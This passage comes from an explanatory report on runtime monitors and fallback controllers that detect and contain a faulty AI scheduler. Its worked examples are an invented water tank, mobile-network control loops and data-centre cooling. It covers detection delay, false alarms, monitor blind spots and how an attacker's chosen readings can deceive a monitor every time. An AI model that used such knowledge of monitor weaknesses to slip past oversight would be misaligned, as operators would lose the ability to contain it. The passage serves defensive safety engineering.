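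The end of the interval can be harder to determine than the beginning. *Process Improvements* reports that carmakers record precisely when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval among the parts of the system but gives very little guidance on how. The water company already has a limit in metres, but a telephone company would first have to decide how many dropped calls amount to a hazardous event.

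### Adding up the response

The total response time is made up of many small steps. A post in the Instrumentation Tools forum discussion *Interlock System Response Time* lists eight for a simple automatic trip, including filtering the sensor signal, the controller's input and program cycles, any timer that screens out noise, and the full movement of the output device. If several controllers are involved, the communication time and each controller's program cycle also count. A hosted model or monitor also adds the delay of its own network link.

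At the tank, suppose the company sets an alarm for staff at 3.6 m, which gives it 30 minutes. The clock starts when the water reaches that level, and all the times below are invented:

| Step | What happens | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge error | The gauge reads up to 1 cm low, so it registers the crossing late | 20 s |
| Sampling | The monitor reads the gauge once a minute | 1 min |
| Detection | The monitor waits for two more high readings | 2 min |
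| Decision | Staff notice the alarm, check a second gauge and decide | 15 min |
| Actuation | The control system disconnects the scheduler and sends the stop command | 1 min |
| Settling | The inlet valve closes slowly, to avoid a pressure surge, and the flow stops | 3 min |
| Total | | 22 min 20 s |

The water would rise another 67 cm and stop at 4.27 m. The first three steps belong to the detection delay and the last three to the detection-to-containment latency. Settling is included because the scheduler's last command affects the tank until the valve has closed.

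The table uses the longest time for each step because *Configuring the safety program*, a Siemens manual for safety controllers, requires the maximum response time to be shorter than the process safety time. Averages would make the tank look safer than it is, because staff who usually answer an alarm in four minutes may take fifteen during a shift change.

Equipment also gets slower with age. A common rule of thumb is that the response time should be less than half the process safety time, but Dearden points out that this margin takes no account of the equipment's design or how long it stays in service. The margin would cover equipment that slows by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. He proposes a more specific test: the combined response time of the sensor, logic unit and final element at the end of their service life must be shorter than the process safety time minus any delay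 from an inexact trip setting. Where there is no better data, he suggests assuming that response times increase by 0.5% a year if there is no reason to expect slowing, 2% for valves in clean service and 7% where deposits or corrosion may build up. These percentages are his judgement, and he advises replacing them with figures based on experience at the plant.

The difference matters at the tank if the company adds an automatic cut-off at 4.2 m as a second line of defence. Without the 15 minutes for staff, the steps in the table take 7 minutes 20 seconds, within the 10 minutes available. But if deposits slow the valve by 7% a year, it takes about 6 minutes to close after ten years, up from 3. The total is then about 10 minutes 20 seconds, and the water passes the limit by about a centimetre. The company could lower the cut-off to 4.15 m, replace the valve earlier, or time the valve at every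 test and act when it becomes too slow.

### Control loops in mobile networks

Mobile networks leave much less time. O-RAN is an open-interface architecture that lets mobile operators run control software from different suppliers on their radio networks. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) describes near-real-time control loops, which repeat every 10 milliseconds to 1 second and can affect hundreds or thousands of users' devices, and slower loops, which take more than a second.

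A monitor that checks each command before it takes effect cannot use the whole loop. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, express the condition as

decision time + checking time + enforcement time ≤ time limit of the loop

*Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026) measures part of this total. In small tests with real network software, sending a control command and receiving the base station's acknowledgement took 2.5 to 6.9 milliseconds. A loop with a one-second limit therefore has more than 990 milliseconds left for the model and the monitor. With a 10-millisecond limit, the two may have as little as 3.1 milliseconds between them.

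An acknowledgement does not prove that the command worked, though. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in network control, treats the acknowledgement and a later change in the network's measurements as separate milestones. Similarly, the water company's valve may report that it has closed while the level keeps rising. Containment is certain only when a later measurement confirms it, and waiting for that measurement also takes time.

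Belter and Głąbowski suggest making a few quick checks before a command takes effect and leaving deeper analysis until afterwards, when its results can inform later decisions. If two controllers conflict and the monitor can't find a solution in time, it rejects the lower-priority action. A check can also become outdated before the command takes effect. In their example, the monitor approves a controller's decision to switch off a radio carrier while traffic is low, but another controller then predicts a rise in traffic, so the monitor has to reconsider. The design is a proposal, and they say that experiments must establish how long the checks take.

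Some radio functions are faster still. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes software that runs AI functions inside a base station, where the radio works in slots of 500 microseconds. The platform checks the deadline at three points and skips, discards or rolls back a late result before it reaches the radio. In the developers' worst test profile, 99.9% of passes through the boundary between the AI function and the radio took no more than 3.6 microseconds, less than 1% of a slot. The method of connecting to the AI function had a larger effect on timing. In the developers' benchmark, with the radio transmitting, a direct call took 5.2 microseconds, while the same request took 181 microseconds through a network protocol on the same machine. A remote model would be even slower. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) notes that a round trip between the base station's processing unit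 and an external controller can take longer than a scheduling decision allows.

### When the fallback can no longer help

An alarm can come too late even if the process is still within its safe limits. Al-Eryani's work on trusted counters in mobile networks, which uses a monitor and a fallback controller, distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones, from which the fallback can still keep the process safe. At the tank, a level of 4.45 m is safe but not recoverable if water is flowing in at the maximum rate, because the valve needs 3 minutes to close and the water rises 9 cm in that time. The highest recoverable level is 4.41 m, even if detection, decision and actuation take no time. Once the valve has slowed and needs 6 minutes to close, the highest recoverable level is 4.32 m.

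The monitor's own calculation adds a delay too. Al-Eryani's monitor needs a series of measurements to work out the network's state at the start of that series. The water company faces the same kind of delay when it estimates the inflow from gauge readings ten minutes apart, and at full inflow the water rises 30 cm in that time. Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms but delays detection, and the next section works out by how much.

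Al-Eryani cites a companion paper with Baroudi, *Bounding monitor reaction delay in runtime-assured radio access networks*, for the longest acceptable delay in such a monitor and the number of applications that can safely share a control loop. The companion paper was still in preparation at the time, so outsiders cannot yet check its formula.

The published paper shows why the permitted delay varies so much. In Al-Eryani's model, overload in one cell spills into its neighbours, and an uncorrected deviation can grow by a fixed percentage at each step. He uses growth of 8% a step to study delay and 48% for some of his other results. At 8%, a deviation doubles in about nine steps, and at 48% in fewer than two. If a step lasted 100 milliseconds, the deviation would double in about 0.9 seconds at the lower rate and in less than 0.2 seconds at the higher one. The tank is simpler because each minute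 of delay adds the same 3 cm.

### Which processes leave room for a person

Power grids have both fast and slow processes. Relays have to disconnect a short circuit within a fraction of a second, and automatic frequency control begins to correct an imbalance within seconds. Control-room staff can call up slower reserves over the following minutes. Maintenance forecasting allows much more time, since a worn bearing may run for weeks after the first warning.

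| Process | Time scale | Can a person contain a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio functions inside a base station | 500 microseconds per slot | No |
| Electrical protection | Fraction of a second | No |
| Near-real-time radio control | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | No, if each command needs a check |
| Unintended acceleration of a car | 500 milliseconds (example) | No |
| Automatic grid frequency control | Seconds | No |
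| Slower grid reserves | Minutes | Yes, with preparation |
| Invented water tank | About 33 minutes from the top of the normal range | Yes, if staff can act without the vendor |
| Maintenance forecasting | Days to months | Yes |

The entries for power grids and maintenance are order-of-magnitude estimates. The radio figures are the lengths of slots and control loops, which limit how long a monitor can take if it checks every command. If one bad command does little harm, a monitor that watches the results may have many loops to act, and a person might be able to handle a fault that builds up over several minutes.

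In maintenance the time budget is long but unknown, because nobody knows exactly when a bearing will fail. It has to cover the wait for parts as well as the repair, because a pump may fail before a part from abroad arrives.

CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and that these requirements matter more when the AI takes part in control. Latency is one of their reasons for wanting a human in the loop. But a person cannot solve the timing problem for the fastest processes, so the operator has to keep the AI in an advisory role or give it an automatic fallback.

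Alarm-management standards such as IEC 62682 treat an alarm as a call for a timely response from a person. If nobody could respond in time, the operator needs automatic protection instead. Another episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* recounts a long dispute in the committee for IEC 61511, the process industry's functional-safety standard, over whether an alarm that prompts someone to push a button is a safety instrumented function. Ed Marszal, the company's president, argues that it is not unless there is an automatic loop. However the alarm is classified, the person's part of the response needs a time limit like every other part.

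The time to allow for staff to respond varies between control rooms. In the tank's time budget, the other steps take 7 minutes 20 seconds, so staff have at most 22 minutes 40 seconds after an alarm at 3.6 m, and about 3 minutes less once the valve has slowed. The company can find out whether that is enough by timing unannounced drills, including some at night. It can then check the results against response times from real incidents, which a later section examines.

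Staff also need the authority to act within that time. A shift supervisor who has to telephone a manager before disconnecting the scheduler may spend most of those 22 minutes waiting for an answer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that stopping immediately can be dangerous, for example when a robot is carrying a load. At the tank, closing the valve faster would save time but could burst a pipe, so the time budget has to include the time a safe stop takes.

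## Setting alarms: false alarms against detection delay

An alarm that sounds at the first odd reading leaves the most time to act, but it also sounds often when nothing is wrong, and control-room staff soon stop hurrying to answer it. The water company has to decide how many false alarms to accept, which largely determines how long a real fault can go unnoticed.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a reading passes a set value, as the alarm at 3.5 m does. The same rule can be applied to a calculated quantity instead of a direct reading. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft coming in to land while a vehicle moves near the runway. The monitor cannot observe the vehicle's true position, so it estimates the risk from a series of noisy readings and compares that estimate with a threshold.

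The water level is a late signal, so suppose the company also monitors the net inflow. Each minute it calculates the surplus, which is the measured net inflow minus the usual figure for that time of day. In normal operation the surplus averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre a minute. The company accepts one false alarm in 30 days, or 43,200 readings. If the readings are normally distributed and independent of each other, it must set the alarm threshold at about 4.07 standard deviations.

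A fault that adds 6 cubic metres a minute would trip this alarm almost immediately. But a fault that adds only 1 would push about one reading in 950 over the threshold, so the company would wait nearly 16 hours on average for an alarm. The rule is applied to each reading separately, so ten moderately high readings in a row count for no more than one.

### The CUSUM rule

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s, adds up evidence from successive readings. It needs two descriptions of the data, one for normal operation and one for the fault. For each new reading x, the monitor works out how probable x would be during the fault, p₁(x), and in normal operation, p₀(x). It then updates a running total S:

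S(new) = the larger of 0 and S(old) + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

The logarithm is positive if the reading fits the fault better and negative if it fits normal operation better. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. For normally distributed data and a fault that raises the average by one standard deviation, the logarithm works out at x − 0.5, with x in standard deviations:

| Minute | Surplus | Added to the total | Running total |
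|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 2.9 |

None of these readings is close to 4.07, but the total is rising. Without the floor at zero, weeks of normal readings would push the total far below zero, and after a new fault it would have to climb back up before the alarm could sound.

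The company has to choose in advance what size of fault to look for. In this example, if the surplus rises by only half a standard deviation, the readings average 0.5, the additions average zero, and the total moves up and down without climbing steadily. A rule designed for the smaller shift would find it sooner. The company needs a second running total to catch an unusually low inflow, which could empty the tank.

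### How quickly any rule can detect a fault

There is a limit to how quickly any rule can work. With γ as the false-alarm interval, counted in samples, the best achievable average delay is approximately

ln(γ) / D

samples, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between faulty and normal data. The divergence is the average amount of evidence that one reading provides while the fault is present, which is the logarithm in the CUSUM rule averaged over faulty data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to language models that start to fabricate, gives an intuitive explanation. A monitor has to collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it can sound an alarm so rarely by mistake, and each reading after the onset supplies D units.

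If the fault does not change the distribution of the recorded data, D is zero and waiting longer does not help. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that D is zero only in this case. When an operator sees only inputs and outputs, the divergence D may be small even if the model's internals have changed greatly, and a small D lengthens the detection delay.

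Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM reaches this limit as the false-alarm interval grows very long. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. Lorden measured the average delay for a fault that begins at the worst moment, after the worst possible readings. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts that Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that measure for any false-alarm interval. Lorden's measure may seem too pessimistic, since the readings before a fault are rarely the worst possible. Pollak proposed averaging over those readings instead, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same first-order limit for his version.

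At one sample a minute, one false alarm in 30 days is one in 43,200 samples, and ln(43,200) is about 10.7. For normally distributed data, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The last column shows how long a surplus of that size would take to raise the water from 3.5 m to the limit of 4.5 m if inflow and demand were otherwise in balance.

| Shift | Divergence | Delay by the formula | Average delay, fixed threshold | Time to fill the last metre |
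|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 5 min | 52 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 21 min | 16 h | 3 h 20 min |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 85 min | 4 days | 6 h 40 min |

The formula is a first-order approximation, and it overestimates the delay at this false-alarm interval. A more precise calculation for CUSUM, with the threshold set for exactly one false alarm in 30 days, gives average delays of about 5, 18 and 61 minutes.

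### Comparing the delay with the time available

At the maximum inflow, the tank's time budget is 33 minutes from 3.5 m. The decision, the stop command and the slow valve together take up to 19 of those minutes, which leaves 14 for detection. By the formula, only the largest shift would be detected within 14 minutes. The middle shift would take between 14 and 33 minutes to detect, and the smallest would take more than 33.

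This comparison is too strict for the surplus, because the 33 minutes apply only if the tank is filling at 6 cubic metres a minute. A surplus that large would be six standard deviations, and one reading would normally be enough to detect it. A surplus of half a standard deviation takes 85 minutes to detect but nearly seven hours to fill the last metre. A smaller fault usually fills the tank more slowly, so the company should compare each fault's detection delay with the time that fault leaves.

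A dangerous fault can produce only a weak signal. Suppose the company monitored only the confidence score that the model returns with each schedule. A bad schedule might lower the score by half a standard deviation and still run every pump at full power. Detection would then take 85 minutes on average, and the tank would overflow long before that.

The formula also gives an average delay, whereas the company based its time budget on the longest times. For a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 10.7, about one detection in twenty takes 40 minutes or more. *CENTRY* (2026), which sets out a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, converts a bound on the average delay into a time by which detection is very likely. That time is more useful for a time budget, but it depends on the model's assumptions and can be much longer than necessary if the bound is loose.

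Because of the logarithm, reducing false alarms adds little delay. If the company set the alarm to give one false alarm in 300 days instead of one in 30, the delay for a shift of one standard deviation would rise by less than five minutes. A better signal helps more. If the company halved the normal variation in the surplus, for example by including the weather in its estimate of "usual", the same fault would amount to two standard deviations instead of one, and the delay would fall from 21 minutes to 5.

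### Rare faults and many monitors

A monitor can have excellent test results and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor judges data in windows, and 1 in every 10,000 windows contains a fault. The monitor detects 99% of the windows with a fault and flags 1% of the normal ones. In 10,000 windows, it will almost certainly flag the one with a fault, but also about 100 normal ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. With one-minute windows, staff would get about 14 false alarms a day.

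Adding a second monitor considerably raises the share of alarms that are real. If it is as accurate as the first, its errors are independent, and staff respond only when both flag the same window, about half of the alarms they respond to are real. The detection rate falls from 99% to 98%. The share of real alarms rises less if both monitors read the same gauge.

*Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (2020) uses the rarity of faults to reduce computation. In its illustration, errors occur in 0.1% of one-second intervals and 90% of the monitor's reports are false, so it reports an error in 1% of intervals. This leaves little for a slower, more accurate check to examine. The 90% is a share of alarms, whereas the 1% in the tank example is a share of normal windows. An operator comparing two vendors' false-positive rates needs to find out which measure each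 vendor uses.

The unit of time can also mislead. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* counts false alarms per token (a word or piece of a word) and warns that a rate per document would differ by a factor of the document's length. For the tank, one false alarm in 43,200 samples means one every 30 days if the monitor samples once a minute, but one every 12 hours if it samples once a second.

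The number of false alarms also grows with the number of monitors. Suppose the company installs 200 monitors across its pumps and tanks, and each raises one false alarm every 30 days. The control room then gets about 7 a day. If each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 100 minutes a day. To reduce the total to one a week, each monitor could raise a false alarm only once every 1,400 days, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would rise from 21 minutes to 29. The company should therefore limit false alarms for the whole control room and divide that limit among the monitors, giving a larger share to those that must detect faults quickly.

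### When the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that each reading is independent of the last, but water demand at 18:01 is much like demand at 18:00. Suppose each reading keeps half of the previous reading's departure from the average, while the overall spread stays the same. Because successive readings then partly repeat each other, each gives only a third as much evidence of a lasting shift as an independent one would. The best average delay for detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 21 minutes to 64. For the same reason, the company cannot make detection sixty times faster by sampling every second instead of every minute.

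Correlation also increases false alarms if the company ignores it. A CUSUM rule with a threshold of 10.7 would give a false alarm every few hours on these readings. For a fixed threshold, *CENTRY* derives the long-run share of readings that exceed it when the monitored score carries over part of its previous value. The spread then depends on both the fresh variation at each step and the fraction carried over:

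variance of the score = variance of the fresh variation / (1 − a²)

where a is the carried-over fraction. If a is one half and an engineer sets the threshold at 4.07 times the fresh variation alone, readings exceed it about once in 3.3 days instead of once in 30. They also tend to come in clusters, so this is not the same as the number of separate alarms. The result holds for a stable baseline with normally distributed variation, and a water company whose demand changes with the season would have to update its baseline regularly.

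CUSUM can use a prediction error only once somebody knows the right answer, which for a pump-maintenance model may be weeks after the prediction. Suppose a crew inspects one bearing a week, and the company will accept one false alarm in ten years, or 520 inspections. At that false-alarm rate, CUSUM takes about 12 or 13 inspections to detect a shift of one standard deviation in the errors. Detection therefore takes roughly three months, plus the wait between each prediction and its inspection.

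The formula also assumes a sudden and permanent change. With drift, the early readings provide almost no evidence, so the delay depends on how fast the error grows.

Even a threshold that works well on validation data may work badly in service. *RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor ranked failures well, but with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on validation data, it averaged 26.5% in the test. Another had a false alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet intervening on its alarms still had a positive estimated cost.

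In one test condition, every real monitor had the same problem in more than half of the episodes where both times could be determined, which was that its alarm came after the last point at which the robot could still recover. The paper cautions that this point often came very early, so a late alarm does not by itself prove that a monitor was slow. It also shows that a monitor could score well just by tracking how long a run had lasted, because all 262 failures were runs that reached the time limit of 220 steps. One monitor, which counted the steps since the robot last made progress, had a near-perfect score of 0.979 for telling failures from successes, where 0.5 is no better than chance. After a correction for run length, the score fell to 0.637.

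### Monitors whose guarantee holds whenever they stop

Many statistical tests are designed to be run once, after a planned number of samples. A runtime monitor repeats the test after every sample, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of even one false alarm over a whole run, no matter when the run ends.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method to check a safety proof while the system runs. A barrier certificate is a danger score for the system's state. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 wherever the state is unsafe, and its expected next value is never higher than its current one. If the tank had a valid certificate and started with a score of 0.02, the chance of ever leaving the safe range would be at most 2%. But when engineers learn the certificate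 from data, the expected score may rise once real conditions differ from the training data.

The monitor tests that condition by placing imaginary bets against it. It starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it at every step by

1 + stake × change in the danger score

If the certificate holds, the score does not rise on average and the monitor's bets make no profit on average. If the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100 units, Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 1%. If the score rises by 0.02 every minute and the stake is 10, the money grows by a fifth each minute and passes 100 units after 26 minutes. By then the score has risen from 0.02 to 0.54, which is still within the safe range.

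This method works with correlated data because the condition concerns the expected next score given everything observed so far. However, the monitor must set each stake before the next reading arrives, and the stake must be small enough that the money can never become negative. The guarantee also covers only one episode at a time. If the water company counted each day as an episode and accepted a 1% chance of a false alarm per monitor, 200 monitors could produce up to two false alarms a day on average.

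The guarantee does not limit the detection delay either. Cao and colleagues offer one setting that makes the monitor more cautious early in an episode and keeps the 1% guarantee. Another favours earlier detection but raises the bound on false alarms. They note that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict an accident. When they combined the monitors with a prepared intervention on a learned robot policy, fewer runs became unsafe, and the extra computation took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

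*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also proves a bound on false alarms but evaluates detection accuracy only in experiments. Its monitor checks the system at fixed intervals, and the bound limits the chance of an alarm before the certificate's condition has failed in any interval. An operator who buys such a product therefore gets a proven limit on the chance of false alarms but has to test the detection delay on faults in its own system.

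### A simulated pair of water tanks

Other monitors estimate the chance of an accident in the near future and let the operator choose the threshold. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) tested one on two simulated water tanks that shared a single supply. Each tank held 100 units and lost 4.3 per time step, and the controller could add 13.5 to one tank at a time. A tank became eligible for water when its level fell below 10 and stayed eligible until it reached 90. The level sensors were noisy and sometimes wrongly reported an empty or full tank.

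The researchers built a simplified model of the tanks in advance and used it to calculate, for each of 51,005 starting conditions, the lowest probability of staying safe for the next ten steps. This took about 24 hours on a large server. While the tanks were running, the monitor only had to estimate the water levels and look up the corresponding probability.

A tank overflowed or ran dry in 74 of 500 trials, each 50 steps long. In one of those 74, the estimated chance of safety began to fall around step 30, and a tank overflowed at step 42. The researchers compared a monitor that used a single best estimate of each tank's level with one that used the whole range of likely levels, weighted by probability. As a benchmark, they also ran a monitor that was given the true levels.

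| Monitor | Average error in the estimated probabilities | Score for telling safe from unsafe (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 1.6 percentage points | 0.828 |
| Range of likely levels | 0.3 percentage points | 0.867 |
| True levels | 1.3 percentage points | 0.870 |

Keeping track of the uncertainty was almost as good as knowing the true level, which is encouraging for operators with imperfect gauges. The researchers also prove that the monitor using the range of levels never overstates the chance of safety. The proof assumes that the simplified model is at least as pessimistic as the real system, that the probabilities for the water levels are accurate, and that the monitor's estimate adds nothing about future safety once the true state is known. They could not prove the first assumption, although their simulations supported it. Accidents occurred in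 about 15% of the trials, far more often than in a real waterworks, so these scores do not show how many of a real operator's alarms would be false.

A monitor can also be made deliberately pessimistic. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a range for each probability in the model instead of a single number. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges would give. This protects against missed dangers when data are scarce, but wide ranges can produce too many alarms, so the method tests where the learned model is too vague and collects more data there.

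### The risk that remains with an imperfect monitor

The operator wants to know how often a fault will cause harm despite the monitor. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* reports that an agent with a runtime safety supervisor completed 92% of its missions under combined attacks and environmental faults. That figure is for the whole system and does not isolate the monitor's errors. A later paper by Kaczmarek, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026, treats them separately. According to Al-Eryani, it models the monitor as an imperfect sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays, and derives an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited period.

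A simpler calculation shows why all of these measurements matter. Suppose the scheduler produces ten dangerous faults a year, the monitor misses 5% of them, and the alarm comes too late for 10% of the rest. About 1.5 faults a year then reach the overflow limit, nearly two thirds of them because of late alarms. If the company measured only the miss rate, it would expect one such fault every two years.

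Kaczmarek's bound holds only when errors occur at random and at measurable rates. Al-Eryani objects that an attacker's false readings have no such rate, because the attacker can choose them to deceive the monitor every time. The bound therefore applies to worn gauges and random noise, but not to deliberate tampering.

Even without an attacker, a miss rate measured on old faults may not apply to new ones. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound on missed detections that is the sum of a chosen error level, a term that shrinks as the number of calibration cases grows, and the statistical distance between the calibration faults and the real ones. With an error level of 5% and 19 calibration cases, the first two terms add up to 10%. A distance of 0.3 would raise the bound to 40%. The company cannot know this distance for a kind of fault it has never seen.

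## Containing a faulty AI component

When an alarm sounds, the water company has to decide how much control to take away from the scheduler. It can correct one command and leave the model connected, or it can stop the pumps. A mild response causes little disruption if the alarm is false, but it may let a faulty model do more damage.

### Six responses, from mildest to most severe

The times and costs in this table are for the hypothetical tank, where the control system takes up to a minute to disconnect the scheduler and the inlet valve takes another three minutes to close.

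| Response | Typical trigger | Time to take effect | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip or rate-limit the output | A command outside its permitted range, or a sudden large change | Under a second | A slightly less efficient schedule |
| Hold the last safe value | A missing, late or malformed schedule | Under a second | Small at first, growing as demand changes |
| Require human approval | A valid but unusual schedule | Up to 15 minutes | Staff time and a late schedule |
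| Hand over to the fallback controller | An alarm on the net inflow, or repeated clipping | Up to 4 minutes | More electricity until staff reconnect the scheduler |
| Go to manual | A fault in the fallback or its gauge | 15 minutes, or an hour if someone has to drive to the site | One person's full attention |
| Shut the process down | A level close to the limit, or no working controller | Up to 4 minutes | No water flowing into the tank |

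Clipping replaces a command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value, and a rate limit restricts how far a command can move in one step. The local controller applies both to every command, so neither needs an alarm to trigger it. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an AI controller that could set a building's chilled water temperature only between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). Limits like these don't stop a wrong schedule whose commands all fall within them. The faulty model also stays connected, so clipping reduces the damage but doesn't contain the fault. The company should count the clipped commands and take further action if the number rises suddenly.

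Holding the last safe value works for short interruptions. If the last good schedule was filling the tank at 2 cubic metres a minute and the controller holds that command, the water keeps rising by 1 cm a minute, and a tank at 2.8 m leaves its normal range after 70 minutes. The held command therefore needs an expiry time. Luo and colleagues set a similar limit on inputs. When a sensor reading was missing, their system used an earlier one, but only from within a set look-back period.

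When schedules need human approval, they have no effect until someone accepts them. This contains the fault only if that person would recognise a bad schedule. In manual operation, staff start and stop the pumps themselves, which works for one tank but not for dozens at once.

A shutdown prevents an overflow but can cause a different accident. Suppose customers uphill lose pressure when the water falls below 1.0 m. Demand is 2 cubic metres a minute during the day and 8 during a three-hour evening peak. If the pumps stop with the water at 3.0 m, the company has 200 minutes to restart them during the day but only 50 during the peak. CISA and its partners ask for AI systems that "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", and in a hospital or a power grid this requirement often rules out switching everything off.

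A shutdown is more severe than a handover to the fallback but takes no longer. Approval and manual operation are slow because they need people. The company should therefore decide in advance which response suits which alarm, rather than work through the list one step at a time during an incident.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Seto, Sha and other control engineers developed the Simplex architecture, a standard design for switching from a faulty controller to a backup. It has an untrusted controller that normally runs the process, a trusted fallback controller that is always ready to take over, and a monitor that switches between them. For a water tank whose pumps are run by a vendor's AI scheduler, the scheduler is the untrusted controller. The fallback could be a rule that starts every pump when the water drops below 3.0 m and stops them at 3.3 m. This rule would raise the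 electricity bill because it ignores the price of power, but an engineer can check it in an afternoon.

Designs of this kind are also called runtime assurance. Al-Eryani explains that they are appealing because they require verifying only the fallback and the switching condition, which are both small and predictable, rather than the learned model. This suits an operator who has access only to the model's outputs and so could not verify the model anyway.

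The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the process. To prevent an overflow, it must switch before the water passes the highest level from which the fallback can recover. A late switch can also let the tank run low, even if the fallback then runs every pump. Suppose the pumps can deliver at most 6 cubic metres a minute. During the evening peak, the tank then loses 2 cubic metres a minute with all of them running, so the level falls by 1 cm a minute, or 1.8 m over three hours. To keep the level from falling below 1.0 m, the water must be at 2.8 m or higher when the peak begins.

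If a faulty scheduler has left the water at 2.2 m when the peak begins, the level is still well within its normal range and no level alarm has sounded. However, the fallback can no longer prevent a shortage, and the level will fall to 1.0 m two hours into the peak. Before the peak, with demand at 2 cubic metres a minute, full pumping raises the level by 2 cm a minute. The monitor must therefore hand over to the fallback at least 30 minutes before the peak to bring the water from 2.2 m to 2.8 m in time. A fixed alarm level cannot ensure this, so the monitor needs a clock and a demand forecast as well as a gauge.

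Any delay in switching to the fallback uses up the same margin. If the pumps are off and the monitor waits ten minutes for more evidence, the level falls another 10 cm, and the fallback needs five extra minutes to make up for it. The first warning must therefore come at least 45 minutes before the peak, rather than 30. Al-Eryani makes the same point about mobile networks, where tuning the monitor to give fewer false alarms uses up part of the margin that the fallback needs.

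According to Al-Eryani, later researchers have relaxed some of the original requirements. Phan and colleagues extended Simplex to neural-network controllers. Mehmood and colleagues removed the need to verify the fallback in advance by deciding at run time whether it is still safe to wait.

### Keeping the fallback within reach

If a monitor only detects faults, the fallback may no longer work by the time it is needed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, proposed changing normal operation to prevent this. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The fallback-safe version also makes a second plan at every step, which must reach a safe state without using the learned component. It adjusts the normal plan as little as possible to keep such a fallback available.

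In one of their simulations, a drone uses a camera to find its position while it crosses a busy road. If the camera system fails, the drone has to land, but not on the road. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone and let it cross only after finding a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a landing plan only after the camera system had failed, crash-landed the drone on the road. The researchers gave the fallback-safe controller a perfect monitor in the drone simulations, so those runs tested planning, not fault detection.

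They tested both together on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. Its estimates became much worse in heavy rain or snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which required only a reliable speed measurement. They used 100 runs to set the monitor's threshold and another 900 to test it, with weather that could worsen during a run.

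With the permitted risk of failure set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the test. Over 80% of the runs in which the monitor stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure. Most of the unnecessary stops were probably responses to real but harmless errors in the position estimate, because the monitor almost never acted when the estimate was good.

The result depends on favourable conditions. The test weather came from the same range as in the 100 calibration runs, and a taxiing aircraft can safely stop almost anywhere. The framework also has no way to return to normal operation after a fault. Applied to the tank, the same approach would forbid any schedule that leaves the water too low before the evening peak, even if the scheduler expects to refill the tank in time. Pumping would be less efficient every day, but the company would never depend on a last-minute intervention.

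### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used this kind of design to control cooling at several of its data centres, as Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, an AI system in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that met a set of safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions.

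The AI software checked each chosen action against limits set by data-centre staff, and the local control system then checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. Staff could leave AI mode at any time, and control would then pass to the rules already installed on site. Gasparik and colleagues provide good evidence of how Google designed this containment. They call the transfer of control seamless but do not report how often staff used it, how long it took or what happened to temperatures afterwards, so their account is weak evidence of how well the containment worked.

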